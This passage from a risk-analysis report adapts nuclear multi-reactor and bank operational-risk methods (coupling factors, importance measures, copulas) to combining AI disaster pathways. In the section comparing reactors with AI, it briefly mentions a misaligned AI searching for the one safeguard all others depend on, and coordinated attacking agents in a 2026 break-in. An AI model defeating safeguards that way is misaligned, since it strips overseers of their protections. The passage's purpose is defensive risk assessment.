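Some of these figures depend heavily on judgement. The team assumed that any loss of cooling water caused by failed pumps would affect both reactors. If only a fifth of them did, the frequency of damage to both reactors would fall by about 20%, and the share due to earthquakes would rise to about two-thirds. The comparison between causes also assumes that analysts have modelled each one with equal realism.

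The team then tested the effect of later safety improvements, including portable emergency equipment and better pump seals. These halved the frequency of damage to both reactors. Accidents due to lost cooling water fell by 94%, but those due to one of the strongest classes of earthquake fell by only 3%. Earthquakes accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining frequency.

### Reactors and fuel pools together

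The site also has two connected pools that store used fuel under water. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, examines one accident that involves both reactors and the pools. A very large earthquake cuts off the power, splashes water out of the pools and makes them leak. The crew has about 10 hours to start refilling the pools and about 22 hours to start spraying water inside the containments. Both jobs need the same portable pumps, water and operators.

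The site has only two suitable pumps, and the team assumed that operators would use them for the reactors before the pools. Competition for the pumps hardly changed the result, because attempts to refill the pools after such an earthquake would almost certainly fail anyway. Competition for a shared resource matters most when the resource would probably have worked for either user alone.

The team estimated that this earthquake would cause releases from both reactors and the pools about once in 32 million years. It would cause releases from both reactors, with or without the pools, about 80 times as often. But an accident that includes the pools could be much worse. In one version, the reactors expose the surrounding population to a total radiation dose of 0.66 million person-rem, and the pools add 1.7 million. The team added these doses together rather than simulating the combined release.

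The NRC did not calculate a total risk for the site. Cooper and colleagues say that a total would have given no new insights, and that they lacked some of the inputs, such as accidents involving the pools and only one reactor. They also considered only accidents that begin with both reactors running, although the pools are at greater risk when one is shut down. So even an experienced regulator with detailed models of every source of radiation on the site did not produce the equivalent of a complete combined curve.

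### What simple addition gets wrong

Suppose core damage at one reactor kills 1,000 people and core damage at both kills 2,000. These death tolls are invented, but the frequencies come from the NRC study.

| Per million years | Simple addition | Counting joint accidents once |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that kill at least 1,000 people | 250 | 237 |
| Accidents that kill at least 2,000 people | 0 | 13 |
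| Average total deaths | 250,000 | 250,000 |

Simple addition overstates by about 5% how often at least one reactor fails. It also leaves out every accident that kills 2,000 people. The average number of deaths is correct because the two errors cancel.

Joint events therefore need a different correction from the double counting in the last section, where two teams list the same deaths and the analyst deletes one of the entries. A joint event kills different people through each pathway, so the analyst should count it as one event and add the deaths from both pathways, which moves it further into the tail.

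Stutzke proves that the average stays the same for any number of identical reactors that face a shared cause, as long as harm is proportional to the number of reactors damaged. For two reactors, let a be the chance that the shared cause damages only one particular reactor, b the chance that it damages both, and H the harm from one damaged reactor. The expected harm is

2aH + b(2H) = 2H(a + b).

Since a + b is the chance that a particular reactor suffers damage, the result is twice the expected harm from one reactor, however strongly the two depend on each other. The same reasoning works for different sources of harm, such as the three AI pathways, if a joint event causes as much harm as the separate events would in total. But if damage to both reactors killed 3,000 people instead of 2,000, the average would rise by about 5%.

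Cascades can raise the total because an accident at one reactor may damage others that would otherwise have been safe. For a site with n identical reactors, Stutzke derives an upper limit of n times one reactor's risk from shared causes, plus n² times its risk from accidents that start at a single reactor. The square appears because an accident could start at any of the n reactors and, at worst, damage all n.

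At the Surry plant in Virginia, a person living nearby faced a yearly risk of early death of 1.8 in 10 million from accidents caused by earthquakes at one reactor, and 0.17 in 10 million from accidents that started inside the reactor. For two such reactors, the total would be about 3.9 in 10 million if accidents never spread between them, and the upper limit is about 4.3 in 10 million, so not knowing how often accidents spread makes little difference there. Stutzke warns that the method does not work for sources as different as reactors and fuel pools, so it could not provide an upper limit for AI.

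### When joint harm differs from the sum

Jacobsen Analytics' *Research Report on Multi-Unit Level 3 PSA* (2019), written for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, tests whether analysts can build a two-reactor curve from one-reactor curves. It considers how many people would die if both reactors released radiation, but not how often this would happen. The number of deaths depends on the weather, so even a single release has a range of possible death tolls.

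Jacobsen Analytics recommends adding deaths rather than probabilities. Adding probabilities is simpler, but the total can exceed 100%, as it did in the earlier example with three pathways. To add deaths, the analyst ranks the outcomes of each release from best to worst, adds the deaths at each rank, and reads the probability from the new curve. If each release has an 80% chance of killing at least 50 people, this method gives two simultaneous releases an 80% chance of killing at least 100.

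The study found that adding probabilities usually overstates the risk, but whether it does depends on the shape of the curves. If each of two releases had a 2% chance of killing at least 100 people and a 10% chance of killing at least 50, adding the probabilities would give a 4% chance of at least 100 deaths, while adding the deaths would give 10%.

Adding deaths at each rank worked well for simultaneous releases, because both met the same weather. When the second release came later, the wind could change, and the method understated the chance of at least 100 deaths by 8% for a 12-hour gap and 19% for a 24-hour gap. A longer gap spread radiation over a wider area and made moderately bad outcomes more likely. It also made the highest radiation doses less likely, so the worst outcomes probably became rarer.

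The method also failed for early deaths from radiation sickness, which occur only above a certain dose. Two doses that are each too small to kill can be fatal together. Jacobsen Analytics tested only one case in which either release alone would cause early deaths, and addition understated the average number of these deaths by 17%. The error rose to 57% with emergency measures such as evacuation, partly because these measures also have thresholds and cover only a limited distance.

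The NRC found a more extreme case, in which two identical, simultaneous severe releases made the risk of early death near the plant 36 times the sum of the separate risks. For some other pairs of releases, the combined risk was below the sum, because the first emergency prompted an evacuation before the second release. The risk of fatal cancer never exceeded the sum, because protective measures limit people's long-term radiation dose.

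Disasters from AI could have thresholds too. Suppose a region has 10,000 hospital beds and normally needs 4,000. A pandemic raises the need to 8,000, which the hospitals can handle. A cyberattack that closes half the beds leaves 5,000, which is enough in normal times. If both happen at once, 3,000 patients have no bed. The average harm from the two disasters would then be higher than the sum of their separate averages, and the tail would be worse still.

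The response to an early disaster might also reduce later harm, as the evacuation did. If companies withdrew a dangerous model after a cyberattack, they could prevent a biological attack that would have used it. An analyst who assumed that joint disasters always cause more harm than the same disasters would separately would miss this.

### A dependency checklist for AI

The NRC's eight categories can help an analyst look for connections between biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control. The AI examples below are possible connections to investigate.

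| Category | Reactor example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting events | Failure of the power grid | Theft of an advanced model |
| Shared resources | Portable pumps | One emergency team that handles every kind of AI incident |
| Shared or connected systems | Switchyard | One monitoring system that checks for both misuse and misalignment |
| Identical components | Cooling-water pumps | Many copies of a model with the same hidden flaw |
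| Proximity | Equipment in the same building | AI agents with access to the same computer network |
| People and organisations | Common training | One manager who can overrule every safety team |
| Spread from one source to another | Hydrogen explosion | A cyberattack that steals a model, which a terrorist then uses to make a pathogen |
| Safeguards that fail under the same stress | Parts that break in the same earthquake | Several safeguards that all fail against a much more capable model |

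*Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) uses a shorter list for reactors: one failure that causes another, shared equipment, similar parts that fail for the same reason, and outside events. All four were important in its simple two-reactor example. The shorter list would be easier to use, but an analyst might overlook the people and organisations responsible for the equipment.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits several categories, since the 700 attacking agents were copies of a few models and used a shared message board. A risk model that treated their failures as independent would have put the chance of such an attack close to zero.

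The NRC team first identified the events that could affect both reactors and then examined other dependencies only for those events. An AI analyst could likewise start with a short list of shared events, such as a stolen model or a sudden jump in capability, and ask each pathway's team what would follow. Each team should also list the emergency staff and systems it relies on. If the biological and cyber teams both rely on the same 20 experts, at least one of their estimates may be too low for a disaster that involves both pathways.

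### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Unlike earthquakes, attackers choose their targets. A criminal who finds a way past one company's safeguards can immediately try it on every other company. The coupling between safeguards might therefore be weak for accidental failures but close to 1.0 when someone is looking for a common weakness. A misaligned AI system might also search for the one safeguard that all the others depend on.

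Attackers can also make the pathways move in opposite directions. If better safeguards make it harder to get help with a pathogen, a terrorist group might switch to a cyberattack, which would lower the biological curve and raise the cyber curve. By contrast, strengthening one reactor against earthquakes does not increase the earthquake risk to another.

The pathways are also less alike than the NRC's reactors. Because the reactors were nearly identical, the team could use one model for both and the same coupling factor in either direction. A loss of control over an AI might often involve a cyberattack, but few cyberattacks would lead to a loss of control, so an analyst would need a separate coupling factor for each direction. AI systems also change much faster than reactors. The NRC could spend years analysing a plant as it was in 2012, but an AI company may replace its main model several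 times in a year.

The most serious difference is the lack of data. The NRC had years of records on power failures and still had to choose its coupling factors largely by judgement. AI has not yet caused a mass-casualty disaster through any of the three pathways, let alone through two at once. Companies could measure some connections directly, for example by testing whether a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards also defeats those of other models. This would show whether the safeguards share a weakness, but not how often anyone would exploit it to kill people.

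Without a reliable coupling factor, an analyst can still calculate the two extremes, in which the reactors fail independently or always fail together. The NRC did this to check its results. For the four types of power loss, its estimates were roughly 35 to 140 times as high as with independent reactors, and 7 to 13 times lower than with reactors that always failed together.

In the invented AI example, biological misuse causes disasters with at least 10,000 deaths at a frequency of 0.0005 per year, and loss of control causes them at 0.0004 per year. The table shows what happens if some of these disasters occur together.

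| Dependence between the two pathways | At least one of the two disasters, per year | Joint event with at least 20,000 deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0009 | 0.0000002 |
| A fifth of biological disasters come with a loss of control | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |
| Every loss of control comes with a biological disaster | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

Going from one extreme to the other cuts the frequency of at least one disaster by less than half but makes the joint event 2,000 times as frequent.

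## Nuclear guidance on adding unlike hazards

Two estimates can be poorly suited to adding if one is careful and the other is rough, even when they use the same unit and count the same kind of event. Nuclear analysts face this problem even at a single reactor, where they know much more about how often pumps fail than about what a very strong earthquake would do. The main concern in the IAEA's guide on risk aggregation is that analysts model fires, earthquakes and equipment failures with unequal realism. The guide treats the arithmetic of adding these hazards as fairly simple.

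### How caution distorts a total

Analysts usually start with equipment failures and operator errors, which they call internal events. For other hazards, they often save effort by assuming the worst. If they don't know where a pump's cables run, for example, they may assume that any fire disables the pump. This is harmless if the estimated risk is still tiny, because the hazard then hardly matters, but it causes trouble if the estimate is large.

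Suppose internal events damage a reactor core 20 times in a million years and fires damage it 10 times, but cautious assumptions raise the fire estimate to 100. The estimated total rises from 30 to 120, and the share attributed to internal events falls from 67% to 17%. The owner might then spend the safety budget on fire doors and neglect the pumps.

Rough methods can also give estimates that are too low. WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study, used simplified methods for fires and external hazards and mostly found that they added little risk. According to the IAEA, later studies showed that external hazards could matter more, depending on the site. An analyst therefore can't fix the problem by lowering every rough estimate.

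### An earthquake estimate that pushed a plant over a threshold

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has proposed a procedure for combining risk estimates that are not equally realistic. Analysts first identify the decision that the total will inform. They then find the largest contributors to the total, examine how realistic each estimate is, and refine the models if doing so could change the decision. An association of reactor owners tested the procedure at two American plants, and the IAEA's guide includes the results.

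The table shows the first plant's estimates per million years. A large early release is a serious escape of radioactive material that may happen before people nearby can leave.

| Cause | Core damage | Share | Large early release | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 54.7 | 67% | 5.9 | 41% |
| Internal events | 17.8 | 22% | 1.0 | 7% |
| Earthquakes | 7.3 | 9% | 7.3 | 52% |
| Internal floods | 1.5 | 2% | 0.05 | 0.3% |
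| Total | 81.3 | 100% | 14.1 | 100% |

The American thresholds are 100 per million years for core damage and 10 for large early releases. A plant above a threshold can still apply to change its licence, but it needs a stronger justification. This plant was below the threshold for core damage and above the one for large early releases.

Earthquakes accounted for only 9% of core damage but more than half of the large early releases. Because nobody had modelled what would happen after an earthquake damaged the core, the analysts had assumed that a large early release would always follow. In the fire model, core damage leads to a large early release only about 11% of the time. At that rate, earthquakes would contribute 0.8 and the total would be 7.6, below the threshold of 10. The true rate might be higher, since an earthquake could also damage the containment, but the total would stay below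 the threshold as long as the rate was under 43%. The owners' group concluded that such an overly cautious estimate could lead to an overly restrictive decision.

In another test at the same plant, adding the hazards made no difference to the seriousness rating. A corroded part had stopped an emergency cooling valve from opening fully. Analysts estimated that this had added about 60 in a million to the probability of core damage, with fires responsible for 97% of the increase. A "yellow" rating, the second most serious of four, starts at 10 in a million, and fires alone added almost six times that. The analysts looked for excessive caution in the fire model, but the easier corrections seemed unlikely to change the rating. Had they considered only internal events, they would have found an increase of 2 in a million and given a lower rating.

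### Importance measures

An importance measure shows how much the total depends on one contributor, such as a pump or an operator's action. Some measures give how far the total would fall if the contributor never failed. Another, called risk achievement worth, gives how many times higher the total would be if it always failed.

The second American plant used risk achievement worth to decide which emergency actions its operators most needed to practise. An action counted as critical if the frequency of core damage would more than double when operators always failed to perform it. The analysts also rated how realistic each hazard model was.

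| Cause | Core damage per million years | Share | Model | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 35.5 | 36% | Cautious | Moderate |
| Internal events | 21.9 | 22% | Realistic | Low |
| Earthquakes | 21.5 | 22% | Realistic | High |
| Internal floods | 14.0 | 14% | Cautious | Moderate |
| Tornadoes | 4.3 | 4% | Cautious | Moderate |
| External floods | 0.9 | 1% | Realistic | Moderate |

More than half of the total came from models that the analysts considered cautious. The label "realistic" is also open to question, because the analysts noted that newer information showed a significantly worse earthquake hazard than their model assumed. A more detailed study of how well the equipment would survive might offset this.

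Four actions passed the test, but a fifth, refilling a water tank after a tube breaks in a steam generator, did not. If operators always failed to do this, core damage from internal events would become 4.1 times as frequent, but core damage from other hazards would not change, so the total frequency would be only 1.7 times as high. The analysts realised that the total could hide important actions in this way, so they added a second test. An action passes it if always failing to do that action would make core damage from any single hazard more than four times as frequent. The fifth action passed this test, and the plant now treats it as critical.

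The owners' group says the large fire estimate obscures actions of this kind. That only partly explains this case, because the fire estimate would have to fall by about 85% before refilling the tank passed the original test. Even with perfectly realistic models, an action that matters for only one hazard can look unimportant when risks from all hazards are added together.

Some importance measures also don't sum to 100%. Suppose a terrorist tries to make a pathogen with an AI model's help once in 100 years on average, and succeeds only if the developer's monitoring and a DNA supplier's screening both fail. Each fails 10% of the time, independently, so an attack succeeds once in 10,000 years on average. Making either safeguard perfect would stop every attack, so each seems to account for 100% of the risk, and together they account for 200%.

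If either monitoring or screening alone always failed, attacks would succeed 10 times as often. If both did, attacks would succeed 100 times as often, far more than the sum of the two separate results. The IAEA warns that the risk achievement worth of a whole system, meaning the factor by which risk rises if the system always fails, can exceed the sum for its components. An analyst who tested safeguards one at a time would miss the hundredfold increase.

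A cautious estimate for one AI pathway could also hide the importance of a safeguard against another. In the worked example, the combined frequency of disasters with at least a million deaths is 0.000301 per year, of which biological misuse contributes 0.0001. If all the biological disasters depended on the two safeguards above, a complete failure of DNA screening would quadruple the total. Suppose the loss-of-control team had cautiously reported 0.002 instead of 0.0002. The same failure would then multiply the total by only 1.4, and screening would no longer count as critical under the plant's original test. The increase in frequency is 0.0009 per year in both cases. Analysts should therefore report this increase as well as the ratio, because it does not depend on other teams' estimates.

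### A brick wall in Hungary

Analysts at Paks, a Hungarian nuclear plant with four reactors, add the risks from many hazards, both at full power and during shutdowns. The IAEA's guide gives each hazard's share of the core damage frequency but not the total.

| Cause | Share of core damage | Caution in the model | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 34% | Moderate | Wide |
| Internal floods | 30% | Moderate | Not calculated |
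| Extreme weather | 23% | Moderate | Fairly wide |
| Internal events | 8% | Low | Fairly narrow |
| Fires | 3% | Moderate | Not calculated |
| Pollution of the river that supplies cooling water | 1% | Moderate | Fairly narrow, partly calculated |

The best-understood hazard, internal events, contributes only 8%. The share for internal floods is high because a new assessment found that a burst high-energy pipe could damage a brick wall, which could collapse and disable vital equipment. The plant's managers decided to strengthen the wall's supports.

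Removing all the risk from floods at full power would reduce the total risk of core damage by 30%. The share from earthquakes would then rise from 34% to 49%, so someone who looked only at the shares might think the plant had become more vulnerable to earthquakes, even though the risk from them hadn't changed.

The managers acted on the flood analysis. The plant uses the total to show that it meets Hungary's limit of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years, but bases proposals for safety improvements on a separate analysis of each hazard.

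The Paks analysts had no uncertainty ranges for fires and internal floods. They combined the ranges for the other hazards and then added a single estimate for each of these two, which moved the total range upwards without making it wider. As a result, a third of the estimated risk contributed nothing to the reported uncertainty.

### Why averages add but ranges do not

Averages still add when the estimates depend on each other, as in the earlier worked example, but the spread of the total depends on whether its parts tend to be high or low together. For three uncertain frequencies X, Y and Z,

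average(X + Y + Z) = average(X) + average(Y) + average(Z)

variance(X + Y + Z) = var(X) + var(Y) + var(Z) + 2[cov(X,Y) + cov(X,Z) + cov(Y,Z)].

Variance measures spread. The covariances in the square brackets are zero if the frequencies vary independently and positive if they tend to be high together.

Suppose each AI pathway causes disasters of a certain size with a frequency of either 0.001 or 0.01 per year, and the analyst considers both values equally likely. The average is 0.0055 per year for each pathway and 0.0165 for all three. The table shows the chance of each possible total frequency. In the middle column, one unknown strongly influences all three frequencies but doesn't fully determine them. The unknown is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and each pathway has a 20% chance of the higher frequency if it is favourable and an 80% chance if it is unfavourable.

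| Total frequency per year | Pathways vary independently | One unknown has a strong influence | One unknown decides all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 12.5% | 26% | 50% |
| 0.012 | 37.5% | 24% | 0% |
| 0.021 | 37.5% | 24% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 12.5% | 26% | 50% |
| Average | 0.0165 | 0.0165 | 0.0165 |

If a regulator set the limit at 0.025, the average would be acceptable in all three columns, but the chance that the true total exceeds the limit is 12.5% in the first column and 50% in the last.

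The IAEA guide's example of adding hazards builds on a 1980 study of the Indian Point plant in New York State. That study plotted a curve for the uncertainty about each hazard (internal events, fires, high winds and earthquakes) and another for the total. The guide repeats the exercise with two sets of illustrative estimates. In the second set, some hazards are much more uncertain, especially earthquakes and high winds, so the total is more uncertain too. The example shows how to present the results to decision-makers and does not involve an actual decision.

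In the first set, the total looks less uncertain than its parts when uncertainty is measured as a ratio, although its standard deviation is larger. The same happens in the AI example if the pathways vary independently. The standard deviation is 82% of the average for each pathway but only 47% for the total, because a high value for one pathway often coincides with a low value for another. If one unknown determines all three, the figure for the total is also 82%. Adding pathways reduces the total's relative uncertainty only if their errors can cancel.

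To handle shared unknowns in their earthquake model, the Paks analysts prepared 1,000 sets of random numbers and used each set to calculate the risk for every strength of earthquake and every operating state. If a pump was unreliable in one set, it was unreliable in every calculation that used that set. They then added the results within each set, which gave 1,000 possible totals. An analyst of AI risk could do the same by choosing one value for each shared unknown and using it for all three pathways before adding the results.

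### AI capability as the shared unknown

The most obvious unknown shared by the three AI risks is how capable future models will be. Underestimating progress could make all three estimated frequencies too low, and adding them would not cancel the error.

A shared cause, such as a stolen model, makes several kinds of disaster more likely in the same period. Uncertainty about AI capability means the estimates may all be wrong together, even if the disasters happen years apart.

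Dependence between the pathways also changes how much an analyst can learn about the other pathways from evidence about one. Suppose new evidence shows that the frequency of biological misuse is 0.01 rather than 0.001. The expected total rises from 0.0165 to 0.021 if the pathways vary independently, and to 0.03 if capability determines all three. In the second case, a company that discovered a serious biological risk would have good reason to revise its cyber and loss-of-control estimates before running new tests for them.

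However, greater capability might not change every risk in the same direction. Better models could help defenders find and repair software flaws, so cyber disasters might become rarer. If high capability meant 0.01 for biological misuse and loss of control but 0.001 for cyber misuse, and low capability meant the reverse, the total would be 0.021 at high capability and 0.012 at low capability. The average would still be 0.0165, but the total could not reach 0.03. Analysts therefore need to ask each team whether its estimate would rise or fall with capability, and by how much.

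The answers are clearest when each level of capability has its own total. A regulator learns much more from "0.003 if progress is slow and 0.03 if it is fast" than from the average, 0.0165, which is correct in neither case. The regulator can then watch for signs of fast progress and tighten the rules if they appear.

### Adding incidents to judgement

A cyber estimate might come from records of past attacks, while a loss-of-control estimate would have to come mainly from expert judgement. Suppose the cyber team estimates, fairly confidently, that disasters with at least 10,000 deaths have a frequency of 0.0003 per year. The loss-of-control team considers 0.00001, 0.0003 and 0.01 equally likely, which gives an average of about 0.0034. Adding the two gives a total of about 0.0037, 92% of which comes from loss of control.

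In this case, the averages give cyber misuse 8% of the disasters, so cutting cyber disasters to a tenth would reduce the total by only 7%. The 8% does not show how much the loss-of-control estimates disagree. Cyber misuse would cause 97% of the disasters if the lowest loss-of-control figure were right, half if the middle one were, and 3% if the highest were.

The high average may be correct. If the experts think there is a one-in-three chance that the frequency is 0.01, that estimate belongs in the total. But if they chose 0.01 as a safe upper limit that they don't expect to be true, it creates the same problem as the assumption about earthquakes at the first American plant. The analyst can't tell which they meant from the number alone, and so has to ask them.

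The teams must also report the same kind of number. Adding their averages gives the average of the total, but this generally doesn't work for medians. If each of three independent frequencies has a 60% chance of being 0.001 and a 40% chance of being 0.01, each median is 0.001, but the median of the total is 0.012 rather than 0.003. The IAEA accepts adding a single figure to an average, but warns that the two may represent very different things, especially if the single figure is cautious.

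Nuclear analysts have disagreed over whether to estimate risk by counting past events or modelling future ones. After the Fukushima disaster, critics complained that risk models gave much lower frequencies for major accidents than a simple count of past accidents did. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, recount that George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, was concerned that this complaint relied on an oversimplified analysis. Whoever was right, the two methods produced different frequencies for the same risk. If an AI analyst counts incidents for cyber misuse and uses judgement for loss of control, some of the difference between the two estimates may come from the methods.

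The contrast is also weaker in the tail. Records can show how often criminals disrupt a hospital, but no cyberattack has killed 10,000 people. To estimate how often one would, the cyber team has to extend its curve far beyond the data, which also takes judgement. The team should therefore be less confident about the worst attacks than about ordinary ones.

*A new framework for multi-hazards risk aggregation* (Bani-Mustafa, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) proposes assessing how trustworthy each risk model is and accounting for this when combining hazards. An analyst applying this to AI risks would have to avoid treating a doubtful estimate as a small risk. Poor evidence about loss of control is a reason to widen the estimate's range in both directions. Multiplying the estimate by a low trust score would only lower it, and leaving it out would count the risk as zero.

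### Whether to report a total

The main argument for calculating a total risk is that people bear the risk from all hazards together. *WGRISK Site-Level PSA Project* (Yalaoui, Akl and Röwekamp, 2017) notes that interest in the total risk of a nuclear site has grown since Fukushima. Some regulators compare the risk of a whole site with their safety goals, while American rules focus on individual reactors (EPRI, 2025).

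According to a Canadian contribution to the IAEA's guide, people can't tell how large the overall risk is from separate figures, or what to fix from a total alone. Reporting both solves this part of the problem. The IAEA recommends that analysts give a plant's managers the average total, a comparison with any limits, a breakdown by cause, an indication of uncertainty, and a description of any excessive caution or missing risks.

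The argument for withholding a total is that people may use it without reading the rest of the analysis. A single number is easy to quote and to compare with a limit, even if most of it comes from one doubtful estimate. The total can also depend on how analysts calculate it. At Point Lepreau, a Canadian plant with one reactor, analysts got a lower total from one model of all the hazards than from adding the results of separate hazard models. As the last section described, the NRC decided not to calculate a total for its two-reactor site.

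For AI, withholding a total seems worse than publishing one alongside the estimates that make it up. Companies and regulators already have to decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, and without a published total they would judge it privately, using assumptions nobody else could check. A useful report would give the total for each level of capability, with and without the loss-of-control estimate, and label each pathway's estimate as cautious, realistic or probably too low. Readers could then see whether a conclusion depends on the weakest estimate.

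Using the total as a pass-or-fail test is harder to justify. Canada's nuclear regulator advises that if a total exceeds a safety goal, analysts should check whether overly cautious assumptions have inflated it before anyone draws conclusions from it. An AI regulator would also need a rule that totals below the limit be checked for missing risks, because a team might have left out its worst scenarios when it had no estimate for them.

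## Bank models of rare operational losses

In the 2000s, banking regulators went further than nuclear regulators and let large banks' own models determine how much capital the banks needed for operational losses, such as those from fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. Capital is money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses before depositors or lenders lose money. The banks had to combine many unlike risks into a single figure, although they had very little data on the worst losses.

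### A loss exceeded once in a thousand years

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of banking supervisors from many countries, writes standards that national regulators turn into rules. Its main standard at the time, *Basel II* (2006), covered credit, market and operational risk. For operational risk, a bank could set aside a fixed percentage of its income or ask to use the "advanced measurement approach", which meant building its own model. The model had to estimate the yearly loss that the bank would exceed only once in 1,000 years.

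Banks sorted their losses by business line, such as retail banking or trading, and by event type, such as outside fraud or system failure. Basel II listed eight business lines and seven event types, which gives 56 combinations, but many banks used fewer categories.

Guidance from the US Federal Reserve describes the usual calculation. For each category of loss, the bank estimates how many losses to expect per year and how large they tend to be. A computer then simulates many years, drawing a number of losses for each year and a size for each loss, and adding them up. The bank combines the categories using a model of how they depend on each other, then takes the 99.9th percentile of the total annual loss, which is roughly the 1,000th largest in a million simulated years.

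The banks' figure covers a whole year's losses, unlike an F-N curve, so ten €20 million frauds in one year count as €200 million. Dependence between categories therefore directly affects this figure but not a sum of frequencies.

Banks had little data on the largest losses, which mattered most. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Operational Risk* (2010), draft guidance for supervisors, gives results from 41 banks that reported three years of losses. They had about 115,000 losses of at least €20,000, but fewer than 40 above €100 million. Each bank had to estimate its own worst year in 1,000 from this combined record of about 120 years, which came from very different banks.

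Banks filled the gap with other banks' losses and with invented scenarios, but their reliance on scenarios varied widely. Scenarios directly accounted for 84% of the capital figure at the median Japanese bank and 33% at the median North American one. Mixing records with judgement makes some parts of the estimate more realistic than others, a problem nuclear analysts also face.

### How a copula links separate risks

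By default, Basel II required banks to calculate the once-in-1,000-years loss for each category and add the results. A bank could use a lower total if it convinced its supervisor that it had estimated the correlations between categories soundly, including for periods of stress.

Many banks did this with a copula, a function that links separate probability distributions without changing any of them. Suppose an analyst ranks every possible year for biological misuse from best to worst, and does the same for cyber misuse. The copula gives the probability of each combination of ranks, such as a typical year for one and a terrible year for the other. The analyst can estimate each pathway separately and choose the copula afterwards.

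The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision surveyed 42 banks and found that 43% used copulas to model dependence between losses, while 29% did not model dependence. Expert judgement was the most common basis for estimating dependence. Of the banks using copulas, 83% chose the Gaussian copula, which links risks the way two correlated bell curves are linked. The Committee warned that the Gaussian copula could understate how often extreme losses occur together.

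The main alternative is the t copula. It starts with two values drawn from the same correlated bell curves, then multiplies both by a shared random factor. This factor is occasionally very large, which makes both risks likely to be extreme at once. Lowering a setting called the degrees of freedom makes large factors more common.

Analysts measure the difference with tail dependence. This is the probability that one risk has an extreme year given that the other has an equally rare one, as "extreme" comes to mean rarer and rarer years. With a correlation of 0.5, a Gaussian copula has a tail dependence of zero. For a t copula with correlation ρ and ν degrees of freedom, the formula is

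λ = 2T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where T is the cumulative probability of a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. A correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom give about 0.25.

The table shows the probability that cyber misuse has an extreme year if biological misuse has one that is equally rare.

| How rare the year is | Independent | Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | t copula, correlation 0.5, four degrees of freedom |
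|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.4% | 25% |

If the two pathways were independent, both would have a once-in-1,000-years disaster in the same year about once in a million years. This would happen about once in 18,000 years with the Gaussian copula and once in 3,800 years with the t copula. An emergency agency that believed the Gaussian figures could plan mainly for one extreme disaster at a time. With the t copula, it would have to expect a disaster from the other pathway in the same year in about a quarter of cases, however extreme the first one was.

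The Gaussian copula differs from independence at any level of rarity that matters in practice. The *Briefest Guide to copulas* makes this point for events that happen once in 200 years. It also reports that the European Banking Authority advised against Gaussian copulas for operational risk in 2015 and considered a t copula with three or four degrees of freedom more suitable.

For AI, the t copula's shared factor resembles a sudden jump in capability or the theft of an advanced model, either of which could make several pathways much worse in the same year. This resemblance is a reason to prefer the t copula, but there is no record of extreme years from which to estimate its parameters. Low correlation would not rule out tail dependence, since a t copula with four degrees of freedom has a tail dependence of about 0.08 even when the correlation is zero.

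*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes copulas among the tools that AI analysts could borrow, and adds that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events.

The choice of categories can also hide dependence between losses. Many banks modelled dependence between categories but assumed that losses within a category were independent, so a bank with few categories left out most of the dependence. An analyst of AI risk who treated all cyber misuse as one category of independent attacks would make the same mistake, since one newly discovered software flaw can lead to hundreds of attacks.

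### Why one loss dominates a terrible year

Suppose a bank has ten operational losses per year, each of at least €1 million. The probability that a given loss exceeds €x million is x^(−1.5), so a loss ten times as large is about 32 times as rare. The average loss is €3 million, so the bank loses an average of €30 million per year.

The probability that a given loss exceeds €464 million is 1 in 10,000. With ten losses per year, a loss that large occurs about once in 1,000 years. The other nine losses in such a year would total about €27 million, so the single loss would account for roughly 95% of the annual total. Ten losses of €49 million each would produce about the same total, but are far less likely to occur in one year.

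Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. When losses are heavy-tailed, a terrible year is usually an ordinary year plus one enormous loss. If losses had a thin tail, as human heights do, a terrible year would usually come from many losses that were each somewhat larger than normal.

If the AI risk pathways are independent and have very heavy tails, the chance that a year's total harm exceeds some very high level is close to the frequency of single events above that level. The combined F-N curve therefore also approximates the chance of an extremely bad year. It does not reliably show the chance of a high total from many small attacks or from several disasters with a shared cause.

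### When the total exceeds the sum of its parts

The once-in-1,000-years loss for all categories combined can be higher than the sum of each category's once-in-1,000-years loss. The sum looks cautious because it seems to assume that every category has its terrible year at once.

Suppose two business lines each have a 0.08% chance per year of losing €1 billion and otherwise lose nothing. Each line's once-in-1,000-years loss is zero, because a loss is rarer than that. The chance that at least one of them loses €1 billion is about 0.16%, so the whole bank's once-in-1,000-years loss is €1 billion, although the figures for the two lines add up to zero. For the same reason, three AI teams in the worked example could each meet a limit that their total exceeded.

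Heavy tails can have this effect even when losses of every size are possible. If the probability of a loss above x falls as x^(−a), an extreme percentile of the total loss from n independent, identical risks is roughly n^(1/a) times the same percentile for one risk. The table shows the result for three risks.

| Tail exponent, a | How much rarer a tenfold larger loss is | Percentile of the total, as a multiple of one risk's | Sum of the three percentiles |
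|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 1.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 times | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 9 | 3 |

In the top row, the total is lower than the sum of the separate figures because the risks rarely cause large losses in the same year. In the bottom row, the total is three times the sum. Three risks give three chances of a loss instead of one, so the once-in-1,000-years loss lies further out in the tail, where losses are far larger.

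The middle row has the same slope as a risk-neutral limit line. Between 10,000 and a million deaths, the invented curves for biological misuse and loss of control fall much more slowly. Real curves must fall to zero because a disaster cannot kill more people than are alive, but that limit is too high to constrain them at a million deaths.

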